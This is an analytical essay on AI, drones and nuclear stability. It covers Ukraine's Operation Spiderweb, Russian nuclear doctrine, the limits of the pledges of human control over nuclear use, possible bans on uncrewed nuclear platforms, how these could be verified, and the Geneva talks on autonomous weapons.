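The SBU claimed to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. Satellite images and the drones' video support a much lower number. Besides Janes, Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* give counts based on such evidence.

| Source | Destroyed | Destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | No separate figure | 41 |
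| American officials | About 10 | About 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more |
| Militarnyi | 13, at two bases | No figure |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 |

Some of the gap could be damage that satellite images can't show, such as splinter holes. Drone video stops at the explosion, so it doesn't show how badly the aircraft were damaged. Janes identified the 12 destroyed aircraft as seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium bombers and one An-12 transport. Russia no longer builds either type of bomber, so it can't easily replace them.

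The SBU also said it had hit 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. OSW, a Polish research institute, could confirm only 12 destroyed or damaged bombers, which it estimated to be nearly 10% of the strike potential of Russia's strategic aviation. Both percentages imply a fleet of about 120 aircraft (41 / 0.34 ≈ 12 / 0.10 ≈ 120), so the sources differ mainly on how many aircraft the drones hit.

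Even losing 34% of its bombers would have left most of Russia's nuclear forces untouched. By common estimates, bombers account for about one in eight of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, and the rest are on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Losing 10% of the bombers would therefore affect roughly 1% of the warheads, and Russia could probably assign those to other bombers.

### Who steered the drones and who chose the targets

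Pilots seem to have chosen the targets and done much of the steering. Footage the SBU released shows ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists. It can send flight data over mobile phone networks, so the pilots may have been in Ukraine, and it can also fly a drone to preset waypoints by itself. Janes concludes that operators probably took manual control near the bases to steer the drones into particular aircraft. Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the operators selected their targets directly.

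AI's contribution is less clear. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". Their warheads then went off automatically on contact with "a specifically designated target". Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine trained the software on old Russian aircraft in a museum, so that the drones would hit the bombers' weak spots.

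Software trained in this way could guide a drone to the fuel tanks of a bomber that a person had already marked, which is a form of terminal guidance. It could also scan a row of parked aircraft and pick a bomber itself. The phrase "specifically designated target" suggests that people chose the target. Even a drone that picked its own bomber might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because the bombers parked at one base are arguably a specific group selected by people. OSW calls the attack the first mass use of drones with AI-based guidance, but nobody seems to have published how many of the drones flew without a pilot.

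The attack also depended on Russia's mobile network. Since then, Russia has often switched off mobile internet in regions where it expects drone attacks, which would cut off pilots who rely on it. A future attacker would need another radio link, or drones that could find the aircraft by themselves.

### How Russia responded

Russia's defence ministry called the operation a terrorist attack. It claimed to have repelled the drones in three regions but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. On 4 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to react in a way that would stop further escalation, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. The foreign ministry's spokesperson alleged that the West had supported the attack. Putin told President Trump by telephone that Russia would respond.

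On the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called the raid a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had carried out large raids before Spiderweb, so it is hard to tell how much of this one was retaliation. Russia also reportedly moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases, although a former intelligence analyst said this could have been a planned rotation. Russia made no publicly known change to the alert level of its nuclear forces.

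### Russian doctrine on attacks against nuclear forces

Under the nuclear doctrine it revised in November 2024, Russia might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on important state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces", in the translation quoted in Salisbury CND's *Playing with Fire*. The attack need not be nuclear. Salisbury CND, a British disarmament group, argues that Spiderweb crossed this red line, and a commentator on the Russian site Pravda.ru also thought the doctrine might justify a nuclear response.

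This is probably too broad a reading, because Russia could still retaliate with nearly all its warheads after the attack. The doctrine also covers conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza that Spiderweb posed no such threat. Another clause covers a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border, but the Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia. Even when one of these conditions applies, the doctrine permits nuclear use but does not require it, so the president still has to decide whether it would be worthwhile.

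An earlier Ukrainian attack fits the clause on response actions better. In May 2024, drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that helps detect incoming ballistic missiles. Losing several such radars could give Russia less time to respond to a nuclear attack. Russia did not respond to the Armavir attack with nuclear weapons either.

### Why no nuclear escalation followed

Russia probably refrained from a nuclear response largely because the attack affected only a small share of its warheads. A nuclear strike on Ukraine would not have brought the bombers back or revealed whether more trucks carrying drones were on the road. It would also have risked war with NATO and the loss of Chinese support, and Russia had plenty of conventional missiles to retaliate with.

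The attacker's identity also mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Russian doctrine is directed at the United States and at preventing a global war, so attacks like Spiderweb in a local conventional war will not bring a nuclear response. CSIS notes that the Kremlin had also reacted mildly when Ukraine used its own drones in earlier strikes on nuclear-capable systems, such as those that destroyed Tu-22M3 bombers in July and August 2023. American help could have made Spiderweb more dangerous, because Russian doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. But American and Ukrainian sources say Washington had no advance notice. Podvig thought Ukraine had probably not needed American intelligence, since "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

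Analysts disagree about what to conclude from this. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow's long-standing threat of a possible nuclear response to conventional attacks on its strategic forces did not stop Kyiv. An Atlantic Council analysis concludes that the risk of nuclear escalation over conventional attacks is exaggerated. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv may now expect attacks on missile bases or strategic submarines to be equally safe, although bombers are less central to Russia's nuclear forces than either.

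The warning seems justified. Russia's restraint after a small loss is weak evidence of how it would react to losing half its submarines. Outsiders also don't know what Russian leaders discussed in private, or whether they would tolerate a series of such attacks.

### From fear for retaliation to more autonomy

Horowitz and colleagues described in 2019 how conventional drones could raise nuclear risk. If a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that drones and AI have made its nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, it fears that it could lose them before it can retaliate. It might then put its forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch without further orders, automate parts of the launch process or plan to strike first. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed carriers that can stay away from their bases for long periods. These measures would make retaliation more certain,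 but they would also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

Su and colleagues add that such a government might build more kinds of nuclear weapons or adopt launch on warning. Under that policy, it would fire its missiles before the enemy's arrive, at the risk of responding to a false alarm.

Autonomous weapons could also lead to escalation without directly threatening a country's missiles. Horowitz and colleagues describe one that attacks a regional command post without its users knowing that the post also relays nuclear orders. Spiderweb came close to a similar mistake. Janes found footage of a drone flying under a Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile, on the wing of a Tu-95MS. The nuclear version, the Kh-102, looks much the same, so neither a pilot nor image-recognition software could easily tell them apart.

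But Horowitz and colleagues point out that cheap autonomous weapons might also help a weaker nuclear state defend itself with conventional forces and so rely less on its nuclear weapons.

Spiderweb supports the first step of the argument, but only for bombers. The bombers were large aircraft parked in the open at known bases, which made them about the easiest nuclear forces to find. Most of Russia's warheads are much harder to reach, so the argument depends on evidence that drones could also threaten mobile missiles and submarines.

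### Finding mobile missiles

A mobile missile travels on a truck that can hide in a forest or a tunnel. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors, robotics and AI could make it possible to follow these trucks in real time. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Lieber and Press assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other sensors watching from a distance.

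A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 16 kilometres away when the next satellite passes. If the attacker then fires a missile from another continent, the truck can drive another 20 kilometres before the missile arrives. The attacker therefore needs to watch the truck continuously or use a weapon that searches for it on arrival. A loitering munition could do both, but it would have to survive over a country with working air defences. Horowitz and colleagues also object that Lieber and Press assume nobody jams or deceives the sensors. That assumption is more plausible in a surprise attack than in the middle of a war.

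Finding one truck is also much easier than destroying all of them. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance against each missile rises to 99%, the chance of destroying them all is about 37%. A single surviving missile could destroy a city, which may be enough to deter the attack.

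Conventional wars provide some evidence of how hard it is to destroy mobile missile launchers. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's Scud launchers for weeks without one confirmed success. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in under two weeks, but Iran was still firing missiles on the last day, even though Israeli aircraft could fly over much of the country. Image-analysis software has improved greatly since Horowitz and colleagues wrote, which weakens some of their doubts, but it doesn't help an attacker see inside a tunnel. Russia could probably absorb losses like Iran's and still retaliate, while a country with a dozen launchers would be more vulnerable.

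### Following submarines

To sink a missile submarine, an attacker must detect a possible submarine, confirm what it is, locate it precisely and track it until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues write that this can take hours or days. Some analysts expect swarms of cheap drones in the air, on the surface and under water to make the ocean "transparent".

Small sensors cover very little of the sea. Assuming each drone could detect a submarine up to five kilometres away, it would cover about 79 square kilometres. Watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take almost 13,000 drones, even with no overlap. Fewer would be needed for a noisy submarine, which is easier to hear, but the attacker would also need replacements for drones with empty batteries. Underwater gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the sea can stay out much longer, but they are too slow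 to follow a submarine.

A drone that finds a submarine must also report it. Underwater messages travel only short distances and at low data rates, so a search over a large area would need relays on the surface or in the air, which the enemy could jam. Arming the drones would save the time a ship or aircraft needs to arrive, but the drones would still have to coordinate their search.

Detecting submarines takes fewer sensors in narrow passages. Horowitz and colleagues write that only British and Chinese submarines have to go through such passages to threaten their main targets. Chinese submarines would have to cross the island chain off China's coast to reach targets throughout the United States, but China can also hit these targets with land-based mobile missiles. Britain has no such alternative, although its submarines can leave to the north or south of Ireland. Its navy could also use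 decoys there or destroy the drones.

Better software could pick out a submarine's sound from background noise more reliably, but drones would still have limited batteries and underwater communication, and an attacker would still have to sink every submarine at nearly the same time. These are good reasons to doubt that drones will soon make submarines useless for retaliation, but they don't rule it out over the several decades that a new submarine stays in service.

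### Dispersal, faster launches and nuclear drones

Governments may act on their fears even if these are exaggerated. During the Cold War the United States feared a surprise attack and kept crewed bombers in the air, while the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Putin later justified Poseidon by pointing to American missile defences. These cases support the claim that governments take risky measures when they fear losing the ability to retaliate, but the American case shows that these measures don't have to involve more autonomy.

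The most useful responses to Spiderweb are fairly ordinary, such as hangars, better guards and more bases. Spreading bombers across more bases has drawbacks. A rival could mistake it for preparation for an attack, and Russia would have to guard more sites if it moved the warheads too. But launching missiles sooner would not protect bombers from drones that arrive within three minutes. An uncrewed bomber would be as easy to destroy on the runway as a crewed one. To benefit from having no crew, Russia would have to keep it in the air for days at a time, risking accidents and lost communications.

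Countries with few weapons and one vulnerable command centre have fewer safe options, and they now have to worry about more possible attackers. Horowitz writes in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that such low-cost precision strikes are accessible to almost any state or militant group. Su and colleagues report that nuclear-armed states have begun to include in their doctrines threats from advanced conventional weapons and from countries without nuclear weapons.

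Ukraine claimed responsibility for Spiderweb almost immediately. If similar drones hit a bomber base during a crisis between two nuclear powers, the government under attack might not know whether its rival, a third country or a militant group had sent them. A third party could therefore widen a war between two of its enemies without hacking either side's weapons.

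## The 2024 Biden and Xi statement and the pledges of human control over nuclear use

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The United States and China had never said this together. Most other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises, some of them broader, but no government has specified which steps between the first warning and the explosion people must control. The Lima wording would allow a weapon like Poseidon to cross an ocean by itself for days, as long as a person had ordered its launch.

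### How the Lima sentence came about

Biden and Xi had agreed to work on the risks of AI at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the sentence on nuclear weapons took "a year of grinding diplomacy". As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a summit in Seoul on military AI. That document called for human control over nuclear weapons in similar terms.

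In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), reporters in Lima asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, what had changed China's mind. He said that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and had it now, and he left the reporters "to fill in the gaps". He described the result modestly, saying he didn't believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. When asked, he said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

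Each government stated the pledge of human control in its own summary of the meeting, and Dawn reported that the Chinese summary echoed the American one. Biden and Xi did not sign a document. Neither government published a definition of "human control" or a way to check that the other was exercising it.

### The American, British and French pledge and the US statute

The Lima sentence on human control mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States, Britain and France had already promised more. In August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they undertook to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. That includes the work of satellites, radars and analysts that informs a leader's decision, and what crews do to carry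 it out.

Britain had already made its own pledge that June in its defence AI strategy, which says that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", according to the Arms Control Association. This is the only pledge that expressly applies at all times, but "political control" could mean little more than orders coming from ministers rather than generals or machines.

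The details of the American position have changed. In 2023 the State Department drafted a political declaration on military AI that repeated the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) points out that the version now in force leaves this wording out. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of Biden's policy, which it probably is. But Biden's policy required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" those tasks, and the 2026 text drops these words. Read literally, the new text might allow a government to automate most of the actions and keep a person in one of them.

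Congress wrote a version of the principle into law in December 2024, in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025. The section makes it American policy that the use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. A system that launches missiles unless somebody stops it would not meet this requirement, so having a human merely on the loop is not enough. However, the section covers only the execution of a decision, and it states a policy without forbidding anything.

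In 2023, members of both parties introduced a stricter bill, which Congress did not pass. It would have barred federal money for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control.

### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

China's own wording is broader than the sentence it agreed to in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. A nuclear-armed drone on patrol is a weapon system, so China's text seems to require human control over the drone itself as well as the order to attack.

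But taking responsibility is easier than keeping control. A commander can take responsibility for an attack that software chose, much as a ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep.

Accounts differ on whether Russia has made a pledge. The Arms Control Association says all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have affirmed the principle, but there was little evidence before 2026 that Russia had done so. In a comment on a 2024 General Assembly resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". The comment was about weapons in general, and Russia also objected to using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them.

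In May 2026, Russia reported to the NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". The report mentions strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, and Kimball quotes a further line that calls the approach "an immutable constant". Earlier claims that Russia had made no nuclear pledge were probably right at the time, but Russia has now publicly committed to human involvement. This commitment is still not equivalent to the Lima promise, because a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons could fairly describe even Perimeter, where officers reportedly took only the last step.

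India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" could cover moving the weapons or raising their alert level as well as using them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", a phrase Russia rejects, over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-armed states to do the same. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul document.

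The Arms Control Association's survey omits two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a pledge about them would be awkward. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, but the wording is the opposite of the human control that the other governments have promised.

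### The General Assembly resolution and the 2026 NPT conference

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so the other four nuclear-armed states could say that the request doesn't apply to them.

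Resolution 80/23 goes further than the Lima sentence because it covers the whole command system. It also asks governments to explain how they put the principle into practice, which none has done in any detail. A nuclear state could support human control and still resist giving a full explanation, since an enemy could use details of the positions people hold in its command system to decide whom to attack or deceive.

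"Initiate" is an odd word in the resolution for what the drafters probably meant. A computer that detects a missile launch and alerts the president has in a sense initiated a decision, even though the president makes it. Warning systems have done this since long before modern AI, so the resolution must mean that a machine may raise the alarm but may not start an attack.

The NPT conference in spring 2026 gave the five recognised nuclear powers a chance to agree on common wording, but it ended without a consensus document, as the previous two had. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, blames the five for forcing out every passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations or even urgent discussions. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". The American delegation concentrated on China's nuclear build-up and said it had proposed multilateral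 talks, in terms that Kimball found vague.

The dispute at the conference was about disarmament, and nothing suggests that human control divided it. But because the conference failed, the pledges remain separate national texts with different wording, and each government can change its own without the others' agreement. In Kimball's view, summits on military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña have not filled this gap because they lacked American, Russian and Chinese support and covered too many subjects.

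### Trump and Xi, September to November 2026

Xi's talks with Trump have produced a broader and vaguer version of the Lima sentence. Before their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that Washington was reportedly willing to talk about AI, but Beijing had already refused to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal. The two presidents met in Washington in September and agreed on a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said these talks would convene by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

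On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These aims were not specific to nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear attack would be a major military action, so on his account the agreement covers nuclear use, as the Lima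 sentence did, and also conventional war.

It also requires less, because a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, for example by watching a screen. Bessent spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that the AI makes, which suggests that the machine decides and a person takes part. He was speaking off the cuff on television, so his exact words may not mean much, but there is no joint text to check them against.

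The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders met before the November deadline for the new dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session at which officials discussed the details.

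The same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a separate joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Still, observers had doubted that China would agree to any nuclear talks. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the declaration "far from meaningful arms control" but "a reasonable down payment on stability".

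Washington and Beijing therefore have one planned dialogue on AI and another on nuclear risk. Human control over nuclear use belongs in both, but officials in each dialogue could easily leave it to the other. The nuclear dialogue has the advantage of including Russia, the only one of the three countries building a weapon like Poseidon.

### From the warning to the explosion

The pledges differ most in how much of a nuclear attack they cover. The table shows where three of the wordings, on their most natural reading, seem to require a person.

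| Step | "The decision to use" (US and China, 2024) | "Informing and executing" (US, Britain and France, 2022) | "Positive human actions in execution" (US statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a warning is real | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Proposing targets | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Ordering the attack | Yes | Yes | Takes for granted that the president decides |
| Sending the order and launching | Probably | Yes | Yes |
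| Steering after launch | No | No, or present missiles would break it | No |
| Changing the target after launch | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

The most important omission from the Lima sentence is warning. If a president learns from software that missiles are on their way and has ten minutes to respond, he still makes the decision, but nearly everything he knows about the attack comes from the software. Even the 2022 wording, which does cover warning, allows AI to do most of the analysis as long as people are also involved. The head of U.S. Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission of deterring attack, because they help to interpret large amounts of data. Kimball quotes this as a sign of how fast AI is entering nuclear operations, but this use of AI is compatible with every American pledge.

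It is less clear whether the pledges cover the choice of targets. After an enemy attack, planners could ask software for a list of possible targets, a practice Kimball calls "adaptive targeting". The president would still decide to use nuclear weapons by choosing from the list, but might not know which targets the software had left out, or why.

Kimball wants rules for both steps. AI that helps with early warning or launch would have no physical connection to launch authority, so that no software error could pass from a sensor to a missile. Armed forces would not use AI to select nuclear targets, in peacetime plans or during a war. Nuclear states would also report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

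Cutting the connection would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but a false alarm could still reach the president because a person would pass it on. The ban on AI target selection would do more to preserve a real choice, but it would be harder to apply because planners already use a lot of ordinary software, and there is no agreed line between a database that sorts targets and an AI that selects them.

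### Fifty-seven hours after the order

Suppose a president decides to attack an enemy naval base with a nuclear-armed underwater drone like Poseidon. He has had a full briefing and confirms the order twice. A submarine crew in the Barents Sea checks the codes and launches the drone. At 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to cross the Atlantic.

That evening the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The president wants to stop the drone, but it is a kilometre deep and can't receive his order. On the second day its sonar detects an obstacle, and its software picks another route. On the third day it reaches the base and explodes.

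The president has kept the Lima promise because a human controlled the decision to use a nuclear weapon. He has also complied with the American statute because the crew performed a positive action to execute his decision. The pledges cover the order he gave on Monday, but they don't require that he still want the explosion when it happens on Wednesday, and by then he didn't.

The word "executing" in the 2022 pledge should not be read as covering the drone's whole voyage. That reading would also cover the flight of a Trident missile, which neither the United States nor Britain can steer or call back, and the three governments cannot have meant to outlaw their own arsenals. Because none of the texts contains a time limit, any reading of the pledge that allows a ballistic missile to fly by itself for half an hour also allows an underwater drone to travel by itself for 57 hours.

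The case is different if the software changes the target. The drone might, for example, find the entrance to the naval base blocked and go to a commercial port 200 kilometres away. If planners had listed that port as an alternative, people would still have approved it as a target, although the software chose which of the two cities to hit. If the software picked the port from its own map, nobody decided to destroy that city. A decision to use a weapon is normally a decision to use it against something, so it would be a poor reading of the Lima sentence to say that the president only has to decide to "use nuclear weapons", though the text doesn't exclude that reading.

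A government could interpret "decision" even more broadly. It could place the drone at sea with instructions to attack if signals from home stopped, and claim that people made the decision when they wrote the instructions. By that reasoning, a fully automatic doomsday machine would also be under human control because someone switched it on, and the pledge would prohibit almost nothing. The pledge is meaningful only if it requires a person to decide after learning what has happened, and a treaty would have to specify this.

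A drone bomber on patrol is also compatible with the Lima sentence as long as nobody has ordered it to attack, because the decision to use nuclear weapons is still open and still belongs to people. But the aircraft could crash, get lost or fall into someone else's hands, and a promise about who makes that decision does nothing to prevent this.

### Keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms

States could also regulate the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. If several states adopted Depp and Scharre's rule that people keep physical control of a nuclear weapon until someone decides on a strike, they would be banning uncrewed nuclear platforms. The United States and China would give up little by agreeing to this, because neither is known to have such a platform.

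The ban is hard to define because it must keep missiles legal, since no nuclear power would sign a text that outlawed its own. Here is how four possible rules would treat a few present and future weapons.

| Rule | Missile in a silo | Drone bomber on patrol | Poseidon, launched on a leader's order | Poseidon, waiting at sea for an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapon on any vehicle without a crew | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
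| No nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle built to return | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, unless the navy can recover it |
| No nuclear weapon leaves its base or crewed carrier on an uncrewed vehicle before the order to use it | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| No nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that can travel for more than 12 hours | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A rule about vehicles that return has a precedent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia later complained that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile because they were unmanned, flew on wings and delivered weapons. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return and fly again. The two governments were still arguing about this and other alleged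 violations when the treaty ended in 2019.

This distinction keeps missiles legal, but it would perversely ban the drone bomber, which a government might be able to call back, and allow Poseidon, which it probably can't call back. A state could also try to evade the rule by declaring that its drone was a slow cruise missile and would not return.

A rule based on when the order is given would better address the real concern. Leaders would have to order an attack before the weapon left human custody, as they do with a missile. The rule would ban both the patrolling bomber and a Poseidon that waits at sea, whatever the vehicles were called. But in a crisis, a president could order drones to attack a target ten hours away, intending to cancel the order if the enemy backed down. The rule would allow this, even though the drones would in effect be on nuclear patrol.

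Only a limit on travel time would ban Poseidon outright. The choice of twelve hours is arbitrary, but the exact number matters little because ballistic missiles need about half an hour and nuclear cruise missiles several hours at most. A 12-hour limit would also ban the nuclear-powered missile Burevestnik, if Russia's account of its test flight is true. The limit would have to apply to how long a vehicle can travel, not how long it travels on a given day, or a navy could comply by launching Poseidon close to the coast. Russia has already built submarines for Poseidon, so it has a strong reason to reject this rule, but it might accept one based on the order.

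The United States and China could therefore agree on a ban while giving up fairly little, but it would not cover the country with the most advanced programme. A bilateral ban would still have some value, because it would restrain two states that can build large drones in quantity and make it harder for either to respond to a rival's nuclear drone by building its own.

### Can anyone check?

Nobody outside a nuclear command system can see whether a person or a machine makes the decisions in it. Schwartz and Horowitz reached this conclusion about a ban on automated launch, and it also applies to the Lima sentence. A Chinese inspector who watched an American launch officer turn a key would not know whether software had written the order, and governments would never give him access to the communications. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS similarly argues that neither side has much reason to adopt the AI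 safeguards that Trump and Xi discussed unless it believes the other will.

States have nevertheless made nuclear promises that they could not verify. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, and in 1998 the United States and China did the same. Neither agreement provided for inspection, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreements did little harm and probably little good. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear use could do more, because officials in each government could cite it when a contractor or a general proposes to automate another step.

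Supporters can also argue that leaders have their own reasons to keep this promise, since few want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. That is true of most leaders most of the time, but less true of one who fears a coup or the sudden destruction of his command centre, or who thinks an automated threat would make an opponent back down. Shared interest has also failed to hold a state to its promise before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

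A ban on nuclear-armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on automated decisions, because it concerns physical objects. Nuclear weapons need guarded storage, special loading equipment and trained crews, and satellites can detect some of these at an airfield. If a base had drones and no bombers, a new warhead store there would be hard to explain. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union altered aircraft to make them easier to count. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States added rounded fairings to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that the Soviet Union could distinguish them from other B-52s by satellite.

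The B-21 shows the limits of this approach. It may one day fly with or without pilots, and a satellite photograph would not show whether anyone was in the cockpit. The air force could modify the uncrewed aircraft so that they physically could not carry nuclear bombs, and let inspectors examine the changes. New START allowed similar conversions, and the United States altered 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, but Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the changes were permanent. The air force would also lose some of the flexibility it wants from a bomber that can fly both nuclear and conventional missions.

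Underwater drones would be even harder to monitor. Satellites can photograph a submarine that carries Poseidon drones while it is in port, but once it is at sea nobody can count the drones it has released. Inspectors could count the drones before the submarine left and after it returned, but only if Russia let them aboard one of its most secret vessels. A weapon placed on the seabed might go unnoticed for years.

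Some less ambitious measures would need no inspectors. Governments could publish the rules that keep people in control, as the General Assembly has urged. Chatham House suggests that the United States and China could tell each other which new military technologies they consider threatening, and how these might lead to nuclear escalation. This could be useful without either government proving anything about its own weapons. An American official might learn, for example, that China would treat a nuclear-capable drone near its coast as the start of an attack.

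## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons and on a list of "elements" for a future agreement. In November a majority wanted a binding treaty, but the conference settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" that may not be legally binding. The talks concern what a weapon does after people have activated it, a subject that the pledges on nuclear launch mostly leave out. But the talks deal with conventional weapons, and no state appears to have proposed a rule in Geneva for an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead.

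### Why one country can block a treaty

The CCW itself mostly sets out procedures, while its protocols limit particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A country that joins the convention has to accept at least two protocols but can decline the rest, so Russia could stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons even if everyone else joined it.

Russia can also prevent the others from writing one, because CCW members decide by consensus and a proposal fails if any of them objects. Members haven't restricted another type of weapon since they tightened the rules on mines in 1996, although they agreed on a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, blames the consensus rule for what it describes as 30 years without any new CCW law on weapons. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions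 did so in separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

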